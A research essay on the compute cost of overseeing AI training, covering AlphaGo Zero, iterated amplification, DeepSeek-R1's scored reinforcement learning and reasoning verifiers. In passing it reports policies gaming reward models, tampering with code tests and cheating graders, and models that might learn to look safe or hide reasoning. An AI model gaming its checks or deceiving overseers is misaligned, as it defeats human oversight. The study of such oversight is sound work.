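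Thomas Anthony and two colleagues at University College London had independently arrived at the same method, which they called expert iteration. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), they used it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect opposite edges of a board, and tested the two halves of the cycle separately. To test distillation, they trained a network to imitate a tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move with no network to guide it. After training on 400,000 example moves, the network, choosing each move in a single pass, won 87 of 162 games against the search, so distillation lost no measurable playing strength in this case.

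To test amplification, they put the network inside the search. The guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games, a lead of about 600 Elo points, although running the network halved its speed. When they gave the unguided search twice as many simulations, it won only 56% of games against its original version, a lead of about 40 points. Doubling the search's compute helped far less than adding the network, which suggests that k alone is a poor measure of an overseer's strength.

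### The strongest player kept its search

DeepMind trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, over 29 million games, and then held a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Without any search, the network alone, playing the move it rated highest, reached 3,055. That is slightly below the 3,144 of the first published AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion in 2015. In the Forethought essay, Ord places the bare network at roughly the level of a human professional.

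The Elo formula predicts that a player 2,130 points behind will win about one game in 200,000. So even after millions of games spent learning to predict the search's choices, the network could not reproduce most of what the search added. Ord describes the end of training as a plateau, where the network can no longer get meaningfully better at predicting its own amplified version. In Hex the network caught up with the search it learned from, but that search was weak and unguided, and a strong search is harder to compress into one pass.

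The player that beat every rival in DeepMind's tournament had five seconds per move, roughly twelve times as long as the search that trained it. At the training speed of 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, five seconds allow about 20,000 simulations, though the match machine may have run faster or slower. The training search therefore had a k of about 1,600 relative to the bare network, but only about 0.08 relative to the tournament player. AlphaGo Zero also won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, an earlier version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, in a match that gave each side two hours per game.

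A reasoning model is in the same position. People use it with its long thinking, so an overseer has to be more capable than the model with that thinking included. AlphaGo Zero didn't need a more capable overseer, because the rules of Go determine the winner just as reliably when the player is far stronger than its teacher.

### What the search cost

The estimate of 1,600 for k comes from counting network runs. The search runs the network about once per simulation, or about 1,600 times per move, while the network alone needs one run to choose a move. The search supplied a target for every position in every game, so the judged share q was 1. Christiano's formula gives an overhead of q × k = 1,600, or 160,000%, compared with the 20% his example allowed.

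That comparison is a little unfair, because the formula treats the policy's practice as the main use of compute, whereas in AlphaGo Zero the search played the games. It is better to compare the search with the training of the network. In the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games and trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.4 billion training passes. If a game lasted 200 moves on average, a figure that Silver and colleagues do not give, the games contained about a billion positions and the searches ran the network about 1.6 trillion times, or some 1,100 times for each training pass. A training pass takes about three times as much work as a plain run, since it also works backwards through the network to adjust the weights, so the search used several hundred times as much compute as the training.

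Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration in Hex with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method in which the network plays without search and training strengthens the moves that led to wins. They started both from the same network and measured progress against the number of network evaluations, including those used in expert iteration's searches. Expert iteration still learned stronger play faster, and it improved steadily from one round to the next. In terms of Christiano's formula, the faster learning more than made up for the slow teacher's extra computation.

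Part of the explanation is how much information a search provides. Ord estimates that a game's win or loss conveys at most one bit, while naming one of the 362 possible moves in Go conveys up to 8.5 bits, or up to 1,700 over a 200-move game. The true figure is much lower, because the network can already predict many of the search's choices. But a search also shows how close the alternatives were. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the search's chosen moves and another on its full distribution of visits. The two predicted the search's move about equally well, but the second was 50 Elo points stronger because it had learned which mistakes were minor and which were serious.

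### Five puzzles and no answer key

Christiano wanted to keep this cycle but replace the search. Christiano (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that a search towards a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, meaning that the stronger system would no longer be trying to do what people want. This problem does not show up in Go. AlexMennen (2018) noted in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that people measure a Go program on a single axis, which does not separate its capability from its alignment.

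A reader of Christiano's post raised a different concern. Games of Go end with a winner, which keeps the network's forecasts tied to reality, but a model that learns from a person who consults the model has no such check. A reply conceded that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded and more likely to be stable, and said this had helped motivate new experiments.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested whether the cycle stays stable when nobody supplies the right answers. An expert, H, works with a model, X, that is learning to answer questions. Four processes run at once:

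- H receives a question, puts a fixed number of subquestions to X, and combines X's replies into an answer. The system records every decision H makes.
- A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H's choice of subquestions and H's way of combining the replies.
- H′ takes H's place and answers a much larger number of questions with X's help.
- X learns to give the same answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

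One of their five tasks shows how this works. A permutation σ sends each of 64 items to another, and the question is where an item x lands after σ is applied 63 times. Since 63 = 31 + 31 + 1, H asks X where x lands after 31 steps, asks where that item lands after another 31, and looks up the last step. At the start of training X's replies are random, so H can answer only questions about two or three steps, which it can do by lookup alone. X learns those answers first. H then uses them to answer questions about six or seven steps, X learns those answers too, and the range keeps growing.

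The other four tasks were:

- finding the value of a variable in a chain of 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z);
- adding up a function over all the inputs that match a pattern with wildcards;
- measuring the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links;
- finding the root of the tree that contains a given point.

H was a short program in every case, and it never saw a whole puzzle. It could ask for single facts and always got the true answer. When X's replies contradicted each other, H returned a question mark instead of an answer.

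Christiano and colleagues compared this with ordinary supervised learning, in which X trains on the true answers. Amplification solved all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower. X was always slightly less accurate than H′ and X together, since it was imitating them. Errors also grew a little with each level of splitting, because a combined answer is right only if several subanswers are right. They did not build up into collapse, the danger the reader had raised. Unlike most questions people care about, though, the puzzles ultimately rested on exact facts.

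### The bill for amplification

Each question took about twice as much computation as supervised learning would have. To produce one target answer, the system called X and H′ between 3 and 10 times each, and X then trained on that answer about 10 times before the system discarded it.

If all calls use the same amount of compute, k is between 6 and 20, because the slow system made 6 to 20 calls for each answer X could have given in one. Each target was used for 10 training passes, which reduces the overhead as much as judging one episode in ten would. That puts q × k between 0.6 and 2, a range that includes the overhead of about 100% that Christiano and colleagues report.

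| | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | Iterated amplification, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow teacher | Tree search guided by the network | H′ splitting the question and consulting X |
| Teacher's network calls per target (k) | About 1,600 | 6 to 20 |
| Training passes per target | About 1.5, at 200 moves per game | About 10 |
| Teacher's calls per training pass | About 1,100 | 0.6 to 2 |
| Source of right and wrong | Rules of Go | True facts plus H's method of combining them |

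Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H, depending on the task. If H had been a person who took a minute over each query, the hardest task would have taken 400 hours of work. Labelling ten million examples at the same pace would have taken more than 80 working years. Christiano and colleagues expect real tasks to need many more queries than these puzzles, but they expect the general pattern to hold because splitting a question can't be harder than answering it unaided.

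This arrangement improves on the 2017 experiments in one respect. In those experiments, the reward model that stood in for human judges scored behaviour without extended reasoning. H′ stands in for the expert, but it consults X several times before answering, so the signal X receives on every question reflects some extra reasoning.

### Why splitting was cheap, and what a reasoning model lacks

The largest saving came from splitting each question only once per round. Without distillation, answering the 63-step question means asking twice where an item lands after 31 steps. Each of those questions needs two about 15 steps, and so on down, for 30 subquestions in all. With distillation, X has already learned the 31-step answers, so H asks only two questions. The saving grows quickly with depth. If each question had ten subquestions, five levels would take more than 100,000 calls, while one level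 takes ten. Christiano and colleagues describe the final model as approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H, although the system never has to run all those copies.

The second saving came from encoding each puzzle only once. A puzzle had at most 128 facts, each a few symbols long, and an answer was often just two symbols, so most of the computation went into reading the puzzle. The system reused the encoding for every question and subquestion about that puzzle, which made training about ten times faster.

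The third was that someone had already worked out how to split the questions and had written programs by hand to do it. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

A reasoning model could still learn from one level of splitting per round, but it lacks the other two advantages. Its developer can encode a shared document once, as the 2018 system did, but most of the model's compute goes into the chain of thought, which it writes anew for each subquestion. Ten subquestions that each need 50,000 tokens of reasoning take 500,000 tokens in total. The ratio k is the same as for a short-answer model, but producing a single target takes far more time and money. No program can split a request to review a legal contract as neatly as it can split a permutation.

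There is also less to gain from the one level that remains. A model that reasons at length already breaks problems into steps, tries them and checks some of them, so a person coordinating several copies may be repeating work a single copy would do anyway. In principle this doesn't stop the cycle. Christiano and colleagues point out that ten copies working together need only be slightly better than one, say 10% better, to give X something to learn. But Christiano also wanted the overseer to understand the policy's output and resist its tricks, and a 10% lead gives much less assurance of that.

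### Hubinger's test of affordability

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, compared the main proposals of the time, several of which used amplification. He judged each proposal on four questions. Two concern safety: whether people would endorse the training objective, and whether training produces a model that actually pursues it. The other two concern competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without losing all of that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

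Hubinger thought the training competitiveness of amplification by imitation, the kind Christiano and colleagues had tested, depended mainly on whether imitation gives a rich enough signal to learn from a modest number of examples. He expected that it would for work that is mostly thinking, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. In his version, the amplified overseer also periodically inspects the model for deception or other dangerous behaviour, and training stalls if models rarely pass. The 2018 puzzles could not test this condition. A developer can instead train the model directly to pass, which takes more of the overseer's time and makes a pass more likely, but the model may learn to look safe to the overseer without being safe.

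Hubinger weighed the same trade-off in each variant. Training the model on the overseer's approval instead of having it imitate the overseer may give a richer signal, because judging is usually easier than producing. He was not sure of this, since a powerful language model could also give a rich measure of how close an answer is to the overseer's, and he worried that a model trained for approval might hide its reasoning. In recursive reward modelling, the amplified overseer trains a reward model and the policy learns from that. This needs feedback but no demonstrations, and it can teach strategies that produce results only after many steps. Adding an ordinary reinforcement-learning objective could make training much more competitive, but it requires running the environment. Training a separate reinforcement-learning agent next to the amplified model puts few limits on the agent, but the developer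 then has to train two models.

Hubinger based none of these verdicts on a compute ratio. In terms of Christiano's formula, he mostly asked how much learning slows down and how often the overseer must step in, and he left open how much compute each of the overseer's judgements takes. That was a natural approach when language models answered at once. For a reasoning model, the compute per judgement matters as much as the other two factors, and his verdicts don't settle it.

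He did see another risk to the overseer's lead. The overseer is always at least as strong as the targets the model learns to imitate, but the model can become stronger than those targets if it finds a more compact way to get the same results. Hubinger thought training had to produce some of this compression to be competitive at all. A scheme that is efficient enough to use may therefore narrow the overseer's lead even when the policy does no long thinking.

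### Long thought as the amplification step

Christiano's 2017 post gave two examples of amplification outside Go: breaking a question into pieces, and having a policy repeatedly update a workspace to "think longer" about an issue. The second example fairly describes a reasoning model. Ord's cycle for language models, in the Forethought essay, relies on the same connection. A model that answers immediately corresponds to AlphaGo's network without search, and the same model reasoning at length corresponds to the network with search.

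On this reading, the policy's long thinking is itself amplification, so the erosion argument looks different. A reasoning model that writes 50,000 tokens to reach a 500-token answer has a k of about 100 compared with a student that must answer immediately. If the student trains on each answer ten times, as X did, the teacher uses about ten tokens for every token of training. That ratio is higher than in the 2018 puzzles and far lower than in AlphaGo Zero's search. The problem arises at the end of the cycle, when developers sell the reasoning model with its reasoning switched on and the overseer faces a policy that is already amplified.

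The reading also leaves out why Christiano put a person in the loop. In the 2018 design, nobody writes down the goal. The expert conveys what counts as a good answer by how they split the question and weigh the replies. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Copies of X can estimate costs, forecast passenger numbers and look for risks, but somebody must decide how much disruption a cheaper line is worth, and the model is supposed to learn these value judgements along with the skill. A longer chain of thought contains no such step unless training adds it.

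*o1 a technical primer* reports that OpenAI's first reasoning model improved greatly on tasks with right or wrong answers but stagnated on more subjective ones, such as creative writing. This is roughly what one would expect if long reasoning resembles AlphaGo Zero's search, which grew strong because it could learn from who won each game. This is weak evidence from one early model, but the tasks on which the model stagnated are the kind for which Christiano wanted a human overseer.

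Human-guided splitting can still produce a harmful plan, because each copy of X works on one piece, and harmless pieces can add up to a plan that no copy, and perhaps not even the person coordinating them, understands. Christiano and colleagues also expected the trained model to find its own ways of treating a problem as a whole, which they considered a strength because solving the parts separately is often inefficient. A person can therefore read the subquestions used to train the model, but cannot assume that the model still works through them.

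Christiano thought longer thinking might make a policy both smarter and better aligned, provided the policy already "wants" to be aligned. A search towards a simple goal would not have that effect. Whether a reasoning model is more like such a policy or such a search depends largely on what scored its answers while it learned to reason.

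## DeepSeek-R1: long reasoning scored by a short program

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, without publishing the model's chains of thought or its training method. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the weights of a comparable model in January 2025 and described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The description is detailed enough to compare the computation used by the policy, which learned to reason at length, with that used by its overseer, a short program.

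### Sixteen answers to each question

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a language model fresh from pre-training. It has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Reinforcement learning turned it into DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. Each training step had four parts:

1. The policy received 32 questions in maths, programming, science or logic and wrote 16 answers to each. A template told it to mark off its reasoning from its final answer.
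2. A program scored every answer. For a maths question, it compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming question, it ran the code on prepared test cases. A separate rule, with equal weight, rewarded the policy for using the template's markers.
3. Training compared each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of all 16 answers to the same question, and computed its advantage, A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation.
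4. The update made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits that keep the policy from changing too much at once.

DeepSeek calls this method group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Suppose all 16 answers use the markers and four are right. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This matches Ord's point that a verdict carries no information when its outcome is certain.

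In 10,400 training steps the policy generated about 5.3 million answers, and the program scored all of them, so the judged share q was 1. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek gave the policy no examples of good reasoning to imitate.

### How the answers grew

The answers grew steadily longer during training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. DeepSeek capped each one at 32,768 tokens and doubled the cap after step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and surged after step 8,000.

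Nothing in the reward discouraged length. GRPO and the older method PPO both penalise the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of itself, but only PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward token by token, so it adds up over a long answer and may hold length down.

The best figures for typical length come from 800,000 examples that DeepSeek later assembled for supervised training, most of them written by a partly trained R1. The maths examples average 6,094 tokens, the programming examples 7,436 and the general ones 1,420. These averages leave out failed attempts at the reasoning questions, because DeepSeek kept only correct answers to them.

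Some of R1's long reasoning was wasted. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that each maths problem has a range of reasoning lengths in which R1 does best, and that accuracy falls substantially beyond it. R1 often goes back over approaches it has already examined. The scoring program gave a right answer the same reward whether the policy reached it directly or after pages of pointless re-checking. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI later deducted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens and gave no credit to attempts that ran out of budget.

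### What the training cost

Before DeepSeek published its costs, Epoch AI cited an estimate by Ege Erdil that reinforcement learning for R1 took about 6 × 10²³ operations, cost about $1 million and generated about 2 trillion tokens. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) gives much lower figures. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, or 101,000 GPU-hours. The later training of R1 took another 41,000, and preparing supervised data took 5,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $294,000, not counting the pre-training of V3-Base.

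The published settings also rule out Erdil's token estimate for R1-Zero. If all 5.3 million answers had reached the length cap, the run would have generated about 210 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of his figure. Epoch AI converts 140,000 GPU-hours on a similar chip into about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. At that rate, the R1 runs used about a quarter of the compute he estimated.

Later runs have been far larger. Beam, a model for coding and other long tasks, trained on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks and made more than 100 million attempts. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes an Alibaba model that operates computers, reports a smaller figure.

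| Reinforcement-learning run | Chip | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | H800 | 101,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1, later training | H800 | 41,000 |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | H100 | 140,000 |
| Qwen-CUA | H200 | 61,000 |
| Beam | GB300 | About 7 million |

The chips differ in speed, so the table understates Beam's lead. It used about 70 times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero, on newer hardware.

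### An overseer that costs almost nothing

To estimate the compute ratio k for a maths question, count the arithmetic on each side. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, which is 74 billion for R1-Zero. An answer of 6,094 tokens therefore takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ operations. Comparing two short expressions should take an ordinary processor far fewer than a billion. Allowing a full billion gives

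k ≈ 10⁹ ÷ (4.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 0.000002

In Christiano's example k was 1,000. Here q is 1, so the overhead from judging, q × k, equals k, about two millionths. Code takes longer to check, but even ten seconds of processor time at 100 billion operations a second would make k only about 0.002. This reverses the arrangement Christiano planned, because the policy does almost all the slow thinking.

A check that uses little compute can still take a long time. DeepSeek's scoring programs were slow enough that it ran them while the GPUs did other work. DeepSeek also said that long evaluation times limited its reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, and that R1's gains there were modest as a result.

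DeepSeek's cost figures don't separate generating answers from scoring them, but a small project, *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), reports the time each took. The group Hon9Kon9ize trained two models to reason in Cantonese. Over 150 steps, the smaller model took 0.99 hours to generate its answers and 0.60 hours to learn from them. Scoring all 19,200 answers took 0.003 hours, or about 11 seconds, which is 0.3% of the generating time.

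The large laboratories' figures are less complete. Beam's run used 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs to run models for every GPU that updated the policy. Reflection AI served a judge model separately for some tasks, but its published GPU counts do not list it. Alibaba split Qwen-CUA's 512 GPUs evenly between generating attempts and training, and automatic evaluators scored each attempt when it ended.

Timings from other projects suggest that generation takes most of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time for a training step, with the highest share for long answers. In *Dockerless* (2026), a coding agent's attempt took 2,308 seconds on average, and scoring took 41 to 180 seconds, depending on the method.

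One exception is *JURY-RL* (2026), which had no known answers and used Lean to verify the most common answer to each question. Early in training, this added about 200 seconds to a step that otherwise took 100, although stored results later reduced the added time.

### Where the thinking went

The program needed so little compute because someone had solved each maths problem before DeepSeek collected it, so the program only had to compare the model's answer with the known one. The ratio k counts only the work the overseer does during an episode, so it leaves out the work exam writers did years earlier. A developer can reuse that earlier work for every attempt without anyone having to repeat it.

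Programming problems need tests instead of answers, and tests also take work. For one set of 7,655 contest problems, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test cases. It then used correct submissions to filter out faulty tests and kept the tests that exposed wrong submissions. Reflection AI gathered several million tasks for Beam and kept just under a million. It wanted tasks with "zero noise in their rewards", and it removed more whenever the policy found a way to cheat. An estimate of oversight that counts only the training run would leave out this work on tests and tasks.

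The program's simplicity also makes it harder to exploit. Christiano worried that a policy would learn to fool its overseer, but a policy can't persuade a program that only compares two numbers. DeepSeek chose not to score reasoning tasks with neural reward models because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training.

### What the score leaves out

An answer-matching program gives full marks to a right answer even when the reasoning behind it is bad. The risk is greatest for the 22,000 multiple-choice science questions in R1's training data, which have four to eight options. If the policy guesses on a four-option question, about four of its 16 answers will be right by luck, and the update strengthens whatever reasoning came before them. Over many questions the effects of luck should largely cancel out, but training would keep strengthening a bad habit that reliably leads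 to right answers, because the program cannot detect it.

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine. It also tried scoring individual reasoning steps, which would have reduced the amount of compute between evaluations, which was Finnveden's concern. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs why the company gave this up: the steps in general reasoning are hard to separate, judging whether an intermediate step is correct is harder still, and the model being trained can exploit a model that scores its steps.

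R1-Zero did poorly on qualities the program did not measure. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English mid-thought. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model compares answers to everyday requests, it scored 24.7, while DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, built on the same base, scored 70.0. The comparison is a little unfair because R1-Zero had no training in conversation.

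Tests for code have a different weakness. The policy can tamper with them or write code that returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. For Beam, Reflection AI therefore added a judge model that examined attempts that had passed their tests and could cancel the reward. The judge saw only the final code change. The company monitored the policy's chain of thought for signs of cheating but did not train against what it found, and it rewrote the judge's instructions during the run as the policy discovered new ways to cheat. So even with automatic tests, the developer needed an overseer that could recognise a kind of failure the tests did not cover.

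### Tasks without an answer key

R1 itself needed to handle requests that no program can score. DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples and ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for reasoning in the right language. The resulting model wrote most of a set of 800,000 supervised examples. DeepSeek then trained a fresh copy of V3-Base on the full set and finished with 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning.

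In this last stage, programs still scored answers to the reasoning questions, while two reward models scored answers to general requests such as creative writing. One was trained for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, and V3 had compared each pair four times. The other was trained for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Both have the same architecture as R1, except that they output a single number.

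A reward model of this kind reads an answer once and writes nothing. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, so k is roughly 1 for the safety model, which reads both the reasoning and the final answer. It is lower for the helpfulness model, which reads only the final summary. Reading takes much less time than writing, because a chip can read many tokens at once but must write them one after another. In experiments in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), a learned reward model lengthened each training step by about 8%, and a simple text-matching score lengthened it by less than 1%.

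For general requests, the overseer was as large as the policy but did no extended thinking, and the policy learned to exploit it. When DeepSeek trained against the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore included general requests only in the last 400 steps. The AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 in the final stage, so people might have a better experience with the model. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate without a separate filter, and Marjanović and colleagues found R1 more prone to harmful output than V3.

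### The reply from slow oversight

R1-Zero is a counterexample to the first step of the erosion argument, that an overseer can judge the policy well only if it is more capable than the policy on the case at hand. The program that scored R1-Zero's answers could not solve any of the maths problems itself, yet its scores were enough to train one of the leading reasoning models of the time. The program never had an advantage in compute, so longer answers could not erode one.

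Defenders of slow oversight can reasonably reply that scoring by a short program works only where answers are easy to check. Christiano proposed his scheme for tasks where checking is hard, and DeepSeek acknowledges the limitation, listing writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build. Christiano also wanted an overseer that understands why an output is good, which a matching program doesn't, even in mathematics. R1-Zero's success is therefore much stronger evidence about how to train capable models than about how to supervise them.

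Cheap checking reaches somewhat beyond mathematics and code. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions, using other language models to mark each answer against a list of criteria. Training with one inexpensive marker, Gemma 4 26B, produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best marker tested, and its grading cost was nearly 99% lower than that of the leading models used as reference judges. Very weak markers did damage, in one case leaving the trained model worse than before training. The reference judges were too expensive to train with, so the experiments don't show whether a costlier overseer would have done better. The judges may also share blind spots with the cheap markers.

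These markers also relied on thinking done in advance, since every question came with its own weighted criteria. Writing an answer key or a list of criteria requires knowing what a good answer contains. Nobody knows that beforehand for a week-long research project or a new drug design, so the overseer has to work it out after the policy has finished.

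## Verifiers that reason, and what their compute buys

An overseer without an answer key has to use compute on every answer it judges. Language models can now do this work, and researchers have measured how much better they judge when they think for longer or check an answer more than once. They have also measured how much the same compute would have helped if the model answering the questions had used it instead. Most of these experiments took place at run time, after training had ended, so they bear only indirectly on training schemes like Christiano's.

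### Reading once or reasoning first

Researchers call a reward model like those in R1's last training stage a discriminative verifier. Running it again on the same answer produces the same score, so a developer can't get a more careful judgement by using more compute.

A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. It may redo a calculation, test the result against the question or solve the whole problem again. Its reasoning varies randomly between runs, so a second review of the same answer can catch a mistake that the first missed. A developer can therefore use more compute to improve its judgement, either by allowing longer reviews or by averaging the verdicts of several reviews. This makes the generative verifier the closest current equivalent of Christiano's slow overseer, though no person takes part.

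Some of the verifiers in *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) are ordinary language models prompted to grade a solution step by step and finish with yes or no. Others were trained for the job. To make the training data, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, wrote four solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and GPT-4o, a stronger model that could see the correct solutions, reviewed them. The team discarded every review with a wrong verdict, balanced the yeses and noes, and trained Llama on what remained. The trained verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than the untrained one to reach the same accuracy.

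At run time, the verifier reviews each candidate solution several times. In each review, it writes out its reasoning and then scores the solution by the probability it assigns to "yes". The system averages each solution's scores and returns the solution with the highest average.

### The cost of a check

Suppose a model writes S solutions to a problem and a verifier of the same size checks each one V times. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total compute, counted in solutions, is

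C = S(1 + λV)

The 1 stands for the compute used to write a solution and λV for the compute used to check it, so λV is the compute ratio k. Singhi and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a review by a trained verifier, so λ = 2. With V = 32 reviews, the verifier can write 65,536 tokens about one solution, and k = 64. The formula leaves out the compute for reading the solution, but this adds only about 1 to k because the system can read the solution once and reuse the work for all 32 reviews.

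Longer solutions again leave k unchanged if the reviews grow in proportion. The team allowed 32,768 tokens for a solution and the same for a review when they tested a reasoning model. At those limits, a k of 64 would take 64 reviews, or about 2.1 million tokens for one verdict.

A high k is therefore possible for anyone with enough compute, but it may not be the best use of that compute. Writing four solutions and checking each one 32 times takes 4 × 65 = 260 units, enough for the same model to write 260 solutions.

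### More checks or more answers

A model that has written 260 solutions can choose among them without a verifier by returning the most common final answer, a method called self-consistency or majority voting. Earlier studies had given voting and verification the same number of solutions, and verification looked better. With 32 checks per solution, verification matched voting while using a quarter as many solutions. But each solution took 65 times as much compute once its checks were included, so verification used about 16 times as much compute in total.

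Singhi and colleagues compared the two methods at equal compute, using up to 256 solutions and up to 32 checks on each. Voting did better when compute was low. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition questions, the trained Llama verifier needed 8 times as much compute to match voting. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and beyond that only checking improved with more compute. Checking eventually beat voting's best result by 3.8%, with 128 times the compute.

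The team repeated the comparison with other models and on two other tests, AIME exams and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). The multiples in the table are relative to the compute that voting used.

| Model solving and checking | Test | Compute for checking to draw level | Largest gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
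| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained verifier | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained verifier | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained verifier | GPQA | – | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, untrained verifier | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The tests were small, with 64 questions in the GPQA sample and 30 in a year's AIME, so a gain of 2.5% is one or two questions on GPQA and less than one on AIME. The pattern across all the rows is better evidence than any single row.

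The row for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, is the most relevant to the erosion argument. Further checking helped even though the verifier was again the same model, so an overseer could still add something after the policy's long thinking. But using 16 times the compute helped very little.

Checking had a much larger advantage over voting on hard problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, the trained verifier improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms, and on the AIME a verifier trained only on easier questions nearly doubled voting's score. The right answer to a hard problem may appear in only a few of the solutions, and a good verifier can still pick it out when voting would discard it. Christiano wanted a slow overseer for hard cases, so these results suit his scheme better than the averages do.

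Singhi and colleagues also worked out how best to divide a growing compute budget, C, between solutions and checks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as C to the power 0.57 and the best number of checks per solution, k, as C to the power 0.39. A tenfold budget should therefore go to about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks on each. The best k does rise with the budget, but slowly, and it takes about 370 times the compute to make a tenfold increase in k worthwhile. Across the models they tested, they advise increasing solutions 1.5 to 2 times as fast as checks.

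### Cheap scores combined with a vote

A discriminative verifier uses very little compute compared with the solver. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained one with 1.5 billion parameters and compared it with Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote the solutions. On AIME 2025 problems, scoring 32 solutions with the small verifier took 2% of the compute used to write them, so k was about 0.02. Checking each solution once with Heimdall took over 50% more compute than writing it, a k of about 1.5. The difference in running time was even larger. Writing the solutions took 24 minutes on one chip, scoring them with the small verifier took under two seconds, and checking each one twice with Heimdall took 57 minutes.

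Choosing whichever of 32 solutions the small verifier scored highest gave 60.8% accuracy, worse than the 66.6% from voting without a verifier. As the number of candidates grew, so did the chance that a wrong answer among them had a high score, and accuracy levelled off and sometimes fell. Combining the scores with the vote, so that an answer needed both votes and high scores, raised accuracy to 69.1%.

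This combination beat Heimdall at every budget below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the compute needed to write 35 solutions. At one time limit, just under 14 minutes, it led by 15.3 percentage points. Above that budget, extra solutions added little and Heimdall did better. The comparison covers only one kind of task and one generative verifier, but it agrees with Singhi and colleagues' results on where compute should go first.

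### Checking only the doubtful answers

If most answers are easy to judge, a verifier can save its long reviews for the rest. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier with two modes in *Solve-Detect-Verify*. The fast mode skips the written reasoning and uses 27 to 40 times fewer tokens. The system first runs several fast checks and accepts their verdict if enough of them agree. Otherwise, it runs a smaller number of slow checks and uses those instead.

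The rest of their system saves compute on the solver's side. When the solver writes a word of hesitation such as "hmm", the system pauses it to find out whether the solution is already complete. If so, the verifier examines the reasoning and points out the first mistake it finds, and the solver gets one chance to try again. With eight fast checks, the full system solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 56.6% for the solver alone, a difference of five problems, and used slightly fewer tokens. On the 2025 paper, the scores were 50.0% and 43.3%, a difference of two problems.

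Stopping early without any verification cut token use by more than half on Chinese olympiad problems, but accuracy fell from 55.5% to 44.4%. Eight fast checks restored accuracy, and total token use was still 20% below the solver's normal level. Accuracy improved most reliably when the system also wrote more solutions. With 16 candidate solutions instead of one, it rose from 67.5% to over 83% on AIME 2024.

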